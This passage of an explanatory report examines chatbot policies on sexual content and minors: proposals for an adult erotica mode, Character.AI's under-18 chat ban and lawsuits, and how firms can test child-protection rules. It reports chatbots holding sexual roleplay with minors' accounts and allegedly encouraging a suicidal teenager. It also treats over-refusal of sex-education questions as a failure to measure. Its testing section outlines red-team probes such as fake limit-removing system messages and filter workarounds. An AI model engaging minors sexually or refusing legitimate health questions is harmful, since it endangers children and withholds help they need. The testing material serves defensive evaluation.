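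Supporters also argue that refusing adults sends them to worse services. The Next Web describes the existing market as a group of smaller companies that attract less scrutiny. An adult who moves from one of these to a large company may gain better privacy, firmer enforcement of the depicted-minor rule and a model that detects when they are in crisis.

This helps adults only if the large company runs the safer service, and it does almost nothing for minors. A fifteen-year-old who uses a companion app with no age check would move to the new service only if he could get access to it. For minors who would never have looked for a companion app, an adult mode inside the chatbot they use for homework is a new temptation.

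### The case against

The clearest objection is that minors would be exposed, because no gate in the table reduces their exposure to zero. Mark Cuban, the investor, predicted that the plan would backfire because parents wouldn't trust the age checks. Fortune's (2025) coverage of his remarks cites a Common Sense Media report in which half of all teenagers regularly used AI companions and a third had chosen one over a human for a serious conversation. Those figures cover companions in general and don't measure exposure to erotica, but they make it plausible that many teenagers would try the mode, so the example's 20% may be too low.

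Emotional dependence is a different kind of objection because it applies even to users correctly identified as adults. Ji treats erotic content as one form of emotional engagement with models. If she is right, banning erotica removes only one source of attachment, and a chatbot that is merely affectionate could do as much harm. The council's warning about suicide also applies more to a chatbot that acts as a devoted companion than to one used for writing explicit fiction.

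Companies usually let adults take risks with their own lives, and many adults would resent a chatbot maker that protected them from a romance they had chosen. Their complaint is fair unless the product is built to deepen the attachment, which a company has a reason to do if it earns more when users stay longer. Altman said that OpenAI wanted more human-like personalities for users' sake and not to maximise usage, but the Journal reported that he had also suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue.

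The research that OpenAI says it wants could settle some of this, though the company has published no plan or date for it. A trial could give a few thousand verified adult volunteers explicit fiction, a sexual AI companion or neither, and compare the three groups. If loneliness or compulsive use rose only in the companion group, OpenAI could allow written erotica for adults but continue to block sexual roleplay. Without such a trial, "long-term research" could postpone the decision indefinitely.

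On present evidence, a mode limited to written fiction seems defensible if every user must prove their age. A mode that relies mainly on age prediction does not, and developers should wait to offer a sexual companion until there is better evidence about its effects on adults.

### Conditions for a launch

1. Everyone who wants the mode proves their age first. If the prediction model still considers the user a minor, the company asks for a second proof of a different kind. Adults without identity documents need a route too.

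2. The company measures how many minors pass the whole gate, using people whose ages it knows, and publishes the result together with the share of adults it turns away. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* recommends that external auditors test OpenAI's age prediction as well as the company itself. The figures should show 16- and 17-year-olds separately, because an average over all minors will hide the group most likely to get in.

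3. A user who gives an age under 18 loses access at once, even on a verified account.

4. The depicted-minor rule holds at least as well with the mode on as with it off. The company has to test this on the version of the model that writes erotica, since good results from a model that refuses all explicit content say very little about one that doesn't. If the new version fails more often, the launch waits, however good the age checks are.

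5. The mode is off until the user turns it on, and explicit content appears only when the user asks for it. Nothing from it carries over into ordinary conversations, where a colleague or a child might be looking at the screen.

6. Written fiction comes first. If the company later adds sexual roleplay, it asks for stronger proof of age. The chatbot never makes a user feel guilty for leaving, and it drops the role immediately if the user mentions suicide or self-harm.

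7. Before the launch, the company decides what would make it close the mode again, for example a wrong-pass rate above a stated limit or a confirmed failure of the depicted-minor rule. It tells users about these limits when they sign up. A serious failure would justify closing the mode overnight, but if the reason is commercial, people who have grown attached to it should get notice and a chance to save what they have written.

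## Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s

A company can also protect minors by withdrawing a feature from them instead of filtering it. In November 2025, Character.AI, an American app on which people talk to AI characters, ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18, who could no longer type freely to a character for as long as they liked. The company had already spent about a year trying to filter those conversations for teenagers.

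### Why filters struggled with this product

Anyone can make a character by giving it a name, a picture and a description, and other users can talk to it. Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families on the Welsh government's education site, explains that characters remember recent chats, take voice calls and stay in role. The company marketed the app as "AI that feels alive", according to eSafety, the Australian regulator. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reported in October 2026 that active users spend an average of two hours a day talking to the characters.

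Users write much of the product, so the company has to police character descriptions from a huge number of strangers. A description can look harmless ("your brother's protective best friend") and still steer most conversations towards romance. Hwb adds that characters sometimes use suggestive language without any prompting, so blocking users' requests is not enough. Long conversations are even harder to filter, because nearly every message in a romance that develops over three weeks is innocent by itself.

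The minor-user rule is also a poor fit for the app's main use. On a general chatbot, a ban on playing a teenager's boyfriend removes a small part of what the product does. On Character.AI, most conversations are first-person roleplay, so the exception for third-person love stories covers very few of them. A filter strict enough to enforce the rule would interrupt many of the conversations teenagers use the app for, and a looser one would allow romantic roleplay.

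### Lawsuits and state actions

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to her lawsuit, he felt he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and didn't respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports, citing court documents, that the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death.

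A suit filed in Texas in December 2024 alleged that the chatbots had promoted self-harm and sexual exploitation in conversations with minors. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that a character called "CEO" held explicit conversations with investigators whose accounts identified them as 13-year-olds. The app was rated 12+ in app stores until July 2024. The same month as the suit, the Texas Attorney General opened an investigation into how Character.AI and fourteen other companies treat minors' privacy and safety.

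In the main court ruling, in May 2025, the federal judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product, along with the question of protected speech mentioned earlier. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not determine what caused the boy's death.

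Garcia's case did not go to trial. In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders, agreed to settle it and four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public. The Los Angeles Times article *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) quotes the parties asking the court to pause the case while they drafted the settlement papers. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost, so the settlement doesn't show that the allegations were true.

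A day after news of the settlements, Kentucky became the first state to sue a chatbot company over harm to children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The complaint alleges that the app exposed children to sexual content and had no effective age verification, parental controls or content filters, according to The State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves To Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats*. In May, Pennsylvania took action over a character that claimed to be a licensed doctor.

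Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the court that their investigations had found possible violations, including minors' exposure to sexual content. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises their notice, which is neither a lawsuit nor a ruling. The states had failed to agree on terms with the company, but they were negotiating again by the first hearing. As far as the public record shows, no court has decided whether the company broke the law.

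### The filtered version for teenagers

In December 2024, days after the Texas lawsuit, Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes a model built to prevent romantic or suggestive exchanges, with stronger filters on what teenagers typed. The company also stopped them from editing the chatbot's replies, which some had done to get around the limits. If a conversation touched on suicide or self-harm, the app showed a link to a crisis line.

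As written, this came close to the minor-user rule, since it covered romance as well as sex, but it often failed in practice. Ryan reports in *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* that testers using accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, or about one every four and a half minutes. Ryan credits the test to the New York attorney general's office, but two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had published the same count in September 2025, so the office was probably citing them. The groups classed 296 of the interactions as grooming or sexual exploitation.

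The testers were adults who chose which characters to talk to, and they worked for groups that wanted tighter rules. Their count also depends on what they counted as a single interaction. The count can't show how often an ordinary teenager met this material or, without a matching test on adult accounts, how much the filters helped. But the testers recorded about six sexual or grooming interactions an hour on a model the company had built to prevent romance with minors, so even with a generous allowance for the testers' choices, the filters didn't work.

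### The decision of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company would lower in steps, Fortune (2025) reported. In place of chat, the company promised ways to make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Teenagers could still generate images, within safety limits, and reread their old conversations, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

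Stories, the main substitute, are guided narratives in which the user makes choices that affect the plot. A fixed set of choices gives a character far fewer chances to court the user, and the company can inspect a story before teenagers play it, which it can't do with an open-ended chat. Removing chat therefore left the company with less to filter, but it still needs filters. Users can write stories for one another, so the company has to check what they publish, and ConductAtlas' copy of the *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, stored in May 2026, still mentions an age-appropriate model for under-18s.

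The company said it was acting on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It told its younger users, "We do not take this step of removing open-ended Character chat lightly" (MEXC News, *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies*). A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protect minors. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families who sued, called the ban "a step in the right direction" (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

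Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI described its steps as more conservative than its peers' in many respects. That is fair if the peers are OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic's app is even stricter because it only allows adults.

### How the company estimates age

To identify minors, Character.AI introduced its own age-prediction model along with the ban. The model uses the kinds of characters a user chats with and other data from the app and outside companies. It applies to new and existing users, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a copy of a report by The Verge. PiunikaWeb (2025) lists login information and activity on the platform among the signals. An adult whom the model wrongly flags can prove their age through Persona, which also checks ChatGPT users. Character.AI says it never has access to the documents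 users submit and that most users won't have to submit one.

Choice of character is an unusual signal of age but probably an informative one, since a fourteen-year-old and a forty-year-old tend to choose different characters. It has three weaknesses. A new account has no choices to analyse, so a minor who enters an adult date of birth may chat freely until the model has enough data. An adult who loves school-based anime will look like a minor by this measure. And once the company has cut someone off from chat, that person stops producing the evidence that could correct a mistake, which makes the outside check more important than it is on ChatGPT.

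The signal can also lead the company to confuse the two rules about minors. Suppose a man of 35 keeps starting romances with characters who are described as schoolgirls. The model may flag him as a probable teenager, and he can then prove with a passport that he is an adult. The depicted-minor rule forbids sexual content with those characters whatever the user's age, so the company needs a separate check that still applies after he has verified his.

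Character.AI doesn't appear to have published how many minors the model misses or how many adults it flags.

### The Welsh guide's claim

Hwb's guide says that Character.AI has no age verification and that users only enter a date of birth, which they can easily falsify. This seems to contradict what the company says about its age model.

Much of the conflict comes from the guide's date. The page is undated, but it says that Character.AI "is working to ban" under-18s from open-ended chat. That passage was therefore written before the ban took effect, when the company's age-assurance system was new or not yet running, and hasn't been revised since. The attorneys general, who have no interest in flattering the company, also provide evidence for the system. According to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*, they say that the company holds users' "declared and inferred ages" and uses their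 data for age assurance, which would require it to infer ages.

The remaining disagreement is about what "age verification" means. Most Character.AI users never go through it in the strict sense, because only people the model flags are sent to Persona. The guide is right that a child can get in, at least at first, by typing a false date of birth, and parents have good reason to act on that warning. But the guide is wrong if it means that nothing ever tests the date. The company used "age verification" for the whole system when it defended its record in October 2026, and it would be clearer if it stopped doing so.

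### What happened after the ban

Very little evidence shows whether the ban worked. In December 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that its staff could easily lie about their age and reach the adult version, where open-ended chat was still available. This confirms that the company asked for no proof of age at sign-up. It doesn't test the age model, because the staff were adults and not flagging them as minors would have been correct. A proper test would need testers to imitate teenage users for several weeks.

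In their notice, the attorneys general criticized the ban more broadly, writing that it covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that minors can circumvent it, and that it leaves out Stories. They are the company's opponents and gave no count of minors still chatting, but their first claim follows from the ban's design and would be true of any ban that depends on an age check.

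The ban depends heavily on that check, as the states' account figures show. By March 2025, users had created more than 21.6 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. That is about one account in ten, and it is a minimum because it leaves out minors who claimed to be adults. The states say the company had no adequate age verification from 2022 to 2025 and had probably classified a significant amount of minors' data as adult data.

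Nobody seems to have published figures on how the ban changed use. Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) gives more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026, while Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* gives roughly 12 million. Neither gives a pre-ban figure for comparison or counts teenagers separately. The company, which was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, attributed its bankruptcy a year after the ban to legal costs and the price of computing power and AI talent.

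It is also unclear where the teenagers went. Presumably some stopped, some lied about their age, and some found another app. Moving to a service like Grok, whose companions took part in erotic roleplay on teenage test accounts that winter, could have left a teenager worse off. Character.AI was well placed to find out cheaply by surveying these users while they still had accounts.

### The rules in December 2026

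Character.AI was still citing its restriction on open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2026, and nothing suggests that it has lifted it since. The restriction is voluntary, and the attorneys general warned that it "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". On 2 December, Character.AI announced that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the auction for the app and was committed to its safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The court still has to approve the sale. A hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, but the states and a court-appointed privacy watchdog asked for another week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

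The states want any buyer to keep restrictions on minors' open-ended chat and to use age checks that don't rely only on a stated birthday. A court order with those terms would make the voluntary policy mandatory. The Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026) lists the chatbot laws that take effect in January in California and several other states. Without a court order, those laws will be the main outside constraint.

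The company says it will not transfer any under-18 accounts or data to the buyer, but keeping that promise depends on accurate age records. If the company has classed a fifteen-year-old as an adult, her account and all her conversations will be transferred too. Before the transfer, the company could run its age model on old accounts again and hold back those whose users may be minors, with little inconvenience to anyone.

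### Removal compared with filtering

If the age check correctly identifies a minor, removing open-ended chat protects them better than filtering it. A filtered chatbot can still fail at any point in a long conversation, as the 669 interactions suggest. Without open-ended chat, a teenager can't drift into a romance with a chatbot on the platform.

A minor whom the age check misses gets the adult version under either approach. Removal may, however, increase the number who are missed. A sixteen-year-old may put up with a restricted chatbot, but losing it altogether gives them a much stronger reason to open a new account with a false birthday.

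Suppose the earlier service, with a million accounts and 88,000 correctly identified minors, has a filtered version that does a minor one-fifth as much harm as the adult version would. Filtering then does as much total harm as putting 17,600 of those minors into the adult version. Removal does less harm than filtering if fewer than 17,600 respond by getting into the adult version or an equally risky app, and more if more do. In general, if the filtered version is *r* times as harmful as the adult one and a share *d* of identified minors move to something as harmful as the adult version, removal does less harm when *d* is smaller than *r*.

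For Character.AI in 2025, *r* was probably high, because the filters let so much through. Removal was therefore the better choice unless a large share of teenagers got around it, and the company was right to stop relying on a filter that had failed. For a service whose filter works well, *r* might be 2%, and removal would be the more harmful policy if just one determined teenager in fifty got around it. The company can estimate *r* by running the same test on teenage and adult accounts, and *d* by following a sample of users after a change.

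Misclassifying an adult as a minor does more harm under removal than under filtering. Filtering takes away romance and some other content, while Character.AI's ban takes away the main product until Persona confirms the user is an adult. The threshold should reflect this difference. If the company considered a missed minor nine times as bad as a flagged adult under filtering but only four times as bad under removal, its threshold would rise from 10% to 20% by the formula given earlier, and it would miss more minors. It can avoid this only by making the appeal quick and open to everyone.

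The calculation also leaves out what teenagers lose. Some used the app to write long fantasy stories with a character who replied, and a guided story with a few choices is a poor replacement. A shy teenager may have practised conversation there. These losses are smaller than the loss from banning teenagers from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which they use for schoolwork and for health questions they can't ask at home. Removal suits a feature whose main attraction is the relationship with a character. A general chatbot can remove only that feature, by refusing to play any persona for minors while still answering their questions.

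### Teenagers already attached to a character

The strongest objection to the ban was that it could harm the users it was meant to protect. A teenager who talks to the same character every night may feel bereaved when it is removed, as many adult Replika users did in 2023. When Character.AI announced the ban, Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represents Garcia, said the company hadn't addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. There seems to be no study of how they coped, which is a serious gap given that the lawsuits were about teenagers in distress.

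The company phased out chat over 27 days with a falling daily time limit, which was better than switching it off overnight. But the first limit was two hours, about the average active user's daily total in 2026. If teenagers' use was similar, many would hardly have noticed a change at first, and most of the reduction would have come in the last weeks.

A time limit also treats an hour on a detective story the same as an hour with a pretend girlfriend, although the minor-user rule should have ended the second one immediately. A company in this position could stop romantic roleplay on the first day, explaining plainly that the character is a program and that the teenager has done nothing wrong, and phase out other chats over two or three months. It would also need to reach the heaviest users before the last day, because a crisis link that appears only when someone types about suicide won't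 help a boy who stops eating. A trained person could contact those users, or their parents if the account has a parental link and there is no sign that home is the problem.

Letting teenagers reread old chats softens the loss of open-ended chat, and some will want to keep what they wrote. But the company needs to check the archive first. If a fifteen-year-old took part in a sexual roleplay as herself, the saved text depicts a minor, and the company shouldn't show it to her again or include it in a download. It may still have to preserve the record for investigators and lawyers.

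The sale could cause teenagers another sudden loss. If no under-18 account passes to the buyer, those who stayed for Stories will presumably lose their accounts when the deal closes, which the company expects around 31 December. The company should tell them the date now and give them time to save their work.

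## Testing whether the two rules hold

Character.AI built a model to keep romantic content away from teenagers and learned from outsiders how often it failed. A company can find such failures before launch by testing its own product properly, but each rule needs a different test, because the user's age should change the answer only under the minor-user rule. The company also has to count how often the model refuses requests it should answer.

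### Changing the user and keeping the request

To test the depicted-minor rule, a small trained team writes a fixed set of prohibited requests, which the model should refuse under every condition tested. The team sends each request from a minor's account, an unverified adult's account and a verified adult's account with any adult-content mode switched on. It then repeats the set with a developer's message permitting erotica and with a fake system message claiming to remove all limits.

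The test set should reflect what people try. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who ask for stories or roleplay that sexualise minors, and others who upload abuse images and ask the model to describe them. A team can write requests of the first kind, but it can't test the second with real images, because possessing them is a crime.

Suppose the team sends the same 500 requests with the adult-content mode off and then on. The model refuses 490 both times, wrongly answers one both times, answers eight only when the mode is on, and answers one only when it is off. All ten answered requests are violations, but the nine with different results also help show whether the mode is responsible. If the mode made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of at least eight of those nine being answered only with the mode on. The mode is probably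 weakening the rule, and the company should fix that before launch.

The team should also keep the user and the scene fixed and change only the character, from a clear adult to someone of uncertain age and then to a minor. With the mode on, the model should write the adult version and leave the sexual content out of the other two. This exposes a model that checks only for words like "freshman" or accepts a stated age of 18 for a character described as a child.

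### Changing the age signal

To test the minor-user rule, the team keeps the request the same and changes how the system gets information about the user's age. A request to play the user's romantic partner works well.

| Age signal | Correct response | Likely cause of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A minor's date of birth at sign-up | Decline | The model breaks the teen rules, or never receives the age |
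| An adult date of birth, but a prediction of under 18 | Decline | The prediction doesn't reach the model |
| An adult date of birth, but the user says "I'm 15" | Decline | The system ignores ages given in conversation |
| A verified adult | Follow the policy for adults | The model applies the teen rules to everyone |

The verified adult is the control. If the chatbot refuses the adult too, the test can't show that the age signal had any effect. ChatGPT restricts erotica for all users, so testers learn little about its teen rules by requesting an explicit story.

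Tests that use single requests will also miss romances that develop gradually. Some test users should follow a script over several sessions, with memory on if the product has it. The script should start with homework or a bad day at school and become affectionate later.

### Missed minors and wrong answers

When a minor gets prohibited content, either the system failed to recognise the user as a minor, or it recognised them and the model still provided the content. Suppose the system misses 12% of minors, the figure reported for ChatGPT, and the under-18 version fails on 2% of tests. If every missed minor gets the content, the combined failure rate is 12% + (88% × 2%), or about 13.8%.

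| Improvement | Combined failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.8% |
| Wrong answers fall from 2% to 1% | 12.9% |
| Wrong answers fall to zero | 12.0% |
| Missed minors fall from 12% to 6% | 7.9% |

Even perfect refusals in the under-18 version would remove less than two percentage points. Halving the number of missed minors removes almost six.

This result assumes that the adult version gives the content to every missed minor. Suppose instead that the system misses a share *m* of minors, the adult version provides the content in a share *a* of attempts, and the under-18 version does so in a share *f*. The combined rate is then *ma* + (1 − *m*)*f*. If the product has no adult-content mode and its adult version wrongly writes an explicit story in 3% of attempts, the combined rate is about 2.1%, and most of it comes from the under-18 version. With the same *m* and *f*, missed minors account for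 the larger part only if *a* is above about 15%.

Reliable refusals also matter more when users keep trying. If failures are independent, a minor who makes 50 requests to a model that fails 2% of the time has a 64% chance of getting at least one prohibited answer. A company should therefore report both the failure rate per request and how many test users get a prohibited answer within a set number of attempts.

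OpenAI uses a similar measure for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n* of an attacker's attempts. But the fixed set of jailbreaks in the same document covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, so good results on it are not evidence about either child-protection rule.

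### Refusals of sex education and disclosures

The team also needs a set of requests that the model should answer. These should include questions about contraception, infections, consent and sexual orientation, as well as messages from teenagers who are under sexual pressure or disclosing abuse. For the depicted-minor rule, the set should also include non-graphic accounts by survivors and essays on novels about abuse.

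OpenAI's February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 offers a simple scoring method, with one measure for unsafe answers and another for whether the model complied with harmless requests. One test set contains innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A teen product needs a similar test set for sex education, with ordinary questions in the words a nervous fourteen-year-old would use.

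Sending the same questions from teenage and adult accounts helps to find the cause of refusals. If the product refuses 2 of 200 health questions from adult accounts and 30 of the same 200 from teenage accounts, the teen rules or filters probably cause most of the difference. The team has to test the complete product, including its filters.

When a child discloses abuse, the model can comply with the request and still respond badly. A reply that defines sexual assault correctly but tells a girl to speak to the stepfather she has just accused should count as a serious error. Graders should check whether the reply responds to what happened, avoids blaming her and helps her find a safe person. People who work with abused children should write those criteria and read a sample of the replies.

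OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors. The card's section on users under 18 describes no separate measure of wrongful refusals, so readers can't tell whether the teen scores improved partly because the model refused more.

### OpenAI's under-18 evaluations

OpenAI announced the under-18 evaluations with ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and publishes them in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The September card for Astra lists six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra scored higher in all six than the comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains were largest for eating disorders and for age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

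OpenAI took many of the cases from difficult real conversations and included adversarial ones. It ran the tests with its under-18 protections on, so the scores measure how the model answers once the system has identified the user as a minor. They don't measure how many minors the system misses.

OpenAI's general tests on difficult cases measure the share of responses that its policies allow. They aren't under-18 evaluations, but they give a sense of how much scores can vary between versions.

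| Date of report | Category | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5, August version | 0.906 |
| October 2025 | Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5, October version | 0.959 |
| August 2026 | Sexual content | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 |
| August 2026 | Sexual content | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 0.836 |
| August 2026 | Sexual content | GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.989 |
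| August 2026 | Sexual content | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.970 |
| August 2026 | Sexual content | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.914 |

In the scores OpenAI published in October 2025, failures on sexual content involving minors fell from 9.4% to 4.1% of test cases. That is a clear improvement, but 4.1% is still a lot for content the company prohibits absolutely. In OpenAI's later set, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than either update of GPT-5.5 Instant. A newer model isn't necessarily better at following a particular rule, so a company should repeat its tests after every update. The two sets shouldn't be compared, because OpenAI changes its test cases, policies and graders over time.

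None of these numbers measures how often the models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI built the general tests around cases its existing models had handled badly. In the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes such tests as close to a "worst case", often with very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models.

The gap can be large. Suppose one teenage conversation in 1,000 is as difficult as the test cases, and the model fails in 4% of those and 0.01% of the others. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.014%, or one conversation in 7,000, compared with 4% on the test.

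Selecting difficult cases can also make a new model look better than it is. If the company chooses conversations in which the old model failed, the old model starts at a disadvantage, and the set may contain no cases where the new model fails. Some cases should therefore come from a random sample of recent conversations. OpenAI also measures some kinds of failure in live use, and publishing a failure rate of this kind for teenagers beside the hard-case scores would make both easier to interpret.

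### Tests with teenage accounts

In April 2025, TechCrunch (2025) tested more than half a dozen ChatGPT accounts with birth dates indicating ages 13 to 17. The reporters began with a sexual prompt and usually needed only a few more messages to get sexual stories. OpenAI blamed a bug and said it was deploying a fix.

The test accounts were registered with the ages of the minors they posed as, so OpenAI's system didn't have to detect a false age. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote erotica for a supposed 13-year-old and only then said that it would have to stop if the user was under 18. OpenAI had the date of birth, but the model either hadn't received it or didn't use it. The test is too small to estimate a failure rate and predates ChatGPT for Teens, but any company could repeat it in an afternoon.

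Common Sense Media tested Grok with teenage accounts, and TechCrunch did the same with ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute instead used accounts registered to adults, to test whether AI systems recognize minors.

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that its staff had held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots. The bots took part in sexual roleplay, including with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the testing manufactured and said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

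Both findings can be true. The Journal examined what happens when someone pushes for sexual content, while Meta counted sexual responses as a share of all responses, including those about homework. A rate of 0.02% is one response in 5,000. A teenager who received 100 responses a day would get a sexual one every 50 days on average, but the sexual responses were probably concentrated among a few users. Meta could have answered the Journal better by reporting how often its chatbots refused when a minor asked for sexual roleplay.

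Other well-known tests cover different subjects. Fortune mentions a watchdog group's 2025 finding that ChatGPT told 13-year-olds how to get drunk and high. The finding raises concern about teenage accounts in general but isn't evidence about sexual content.

### The legal obstacle to testing for CSAM

A tester who gets an image generator to produce CSAM may have committed a serious crime. OpenAI says American law prohibits testing models with such material, even if it is simulated. The company has supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, that would protect companies taking responsible steps to detect and reduce AI-generated abuse material.

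The law on wholly generated images is less settled than OpenAI's statement suggests, but no sensible company would ask its staff to risk prosecution by trying to generate them. Text is easier to test in the United States, where the law restricts it less. A company should still take legal advice and limit who can see the results.

Britain has gone further towards a solution. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute, explains that developers have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods because creating or possessing the material is illegal in all contexts. In a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), a speaker warned that testers who created illegal images could face prosecution.

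In November 2025, the UK government announced a plan to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test AI models, according to the press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the testers could check models before release, though some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

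Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 29 June 2026, allows the government to make regulations creating defences for authorised testers. The regulations can also set conditions, fees and penalties for breaches. Section 111 alone doesn't protect testers. They need both the regulations and an authorisation, and should check that these cover the planned test before starting.

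The Act lets these defences cover text models as well as image models, because its list of offences includes publishing obscene material and possessing instructions for abusing children. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explains in a letter that the government widened its original proposal to include extreme pornography, intimate images shared without consent and advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025).

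AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. It is working with the Home Office on safeguards to prevent leaks, limit what testers do and protect their wellbeing. The restrictions are sensible, since a loose scheme would give offenders an excuse and create more of the material it was meant to prevent. But a small company may have to rely on someone else's test, which may not cover its version of the model.

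A company without authorisation can still test parts of an image product:

- It can disconnect the image generator and check whether the language model would have sent it a prohibited request.
- It can test an age classifier on ordinary photographs of clothed people whose ages it knows, with their consent or their parents'.
- It can add the fingerprints of harmless files to a test copy of its hash list and check that the system blocks them.

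Lawyers should approve the first of these in advance, because some laws also punish attempts. Passing all three wouldn't prove that the complete product is safe, because a request with no suspicious words may still produce an illegal image that the age classifier misjudges.

AISI warns that even after an authorised pre-release test, offenders will keep trying to misuse models, particularly open-weight ones. Its protocol with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, therefore includes advice for developers as well as monitoring and access controls for the platforms that distribute models.

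### What zero failures can show

At 95% confidence, finding no failures in 300 independent tests rules out only failure rates above about 1%, so a company can't conclude from this result that its model never breaks the rule. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

After *n* tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 47,000 in total to support the same claim. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 prohibited outputs from a million similar requests.

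The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred versions of the same ten requests may provide little more evidence than the original ten, because the model is likely to treat versions of the same request alike. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test. People looking for prohibited content try unusual requests until one works, so a low rate on a random sample doesn't mean a determined user will fail.

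With 30,000 answers to grade, a company will probably use a model as the grader. The teen policies that OpenAI released for developers can serve as its instructions. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers would report about 300 failures for a perfect model. A grader could also miss all of a bad model's failures, so people have to check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest.

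### The demand for outside proof

Child-safety experts interviewed by Engadget in August 2026 differed in their enthusiasm for ChatGPT for Teens, but all said it needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it to parents and young people. They also wanted OpenAI to be more open about how its safeguards work.

OpenAI publishes more than a general promise. Its system cards name the categories, compare models and state that scores on hard cases are not everyday rates. OpenAI also has real conversations to draw on, which outsiders usually lack, and it has a reason to withhold its test requests, since publishing them would help people look for gaps. However, OpenAI writes the policy, chooses the cases and decides how to grade the answers. Its scores are therefore useful for comparing its own models but are much weaker evidence that a parent can rely on the product.

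The experts are right to ask for more, and a company could provide it for the minor-user rule without much difficulty. It could give an outside group test accounts with each age signal already set. The group would keep its requests secret until the test ended, then publish the failures and wrongful refusals for a named version of the product. This would avoid the main weakness of journalists' tests, which is that reporters can't control how the system classifies them.

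Testing whether a system recognizes minor users requires real teenagers, because an adult pretending to be 14 may not behave like a 14-year-old. With the teenagers' and their parents' consent, the outside group could confirm their ages and ask the company only how its system had classified their existing accounts, without exposing them to sexual content. Volunteers may be more honest about their ages than other teenagers, so the group should report separately on those who had entered an adult date of birth before the study began.
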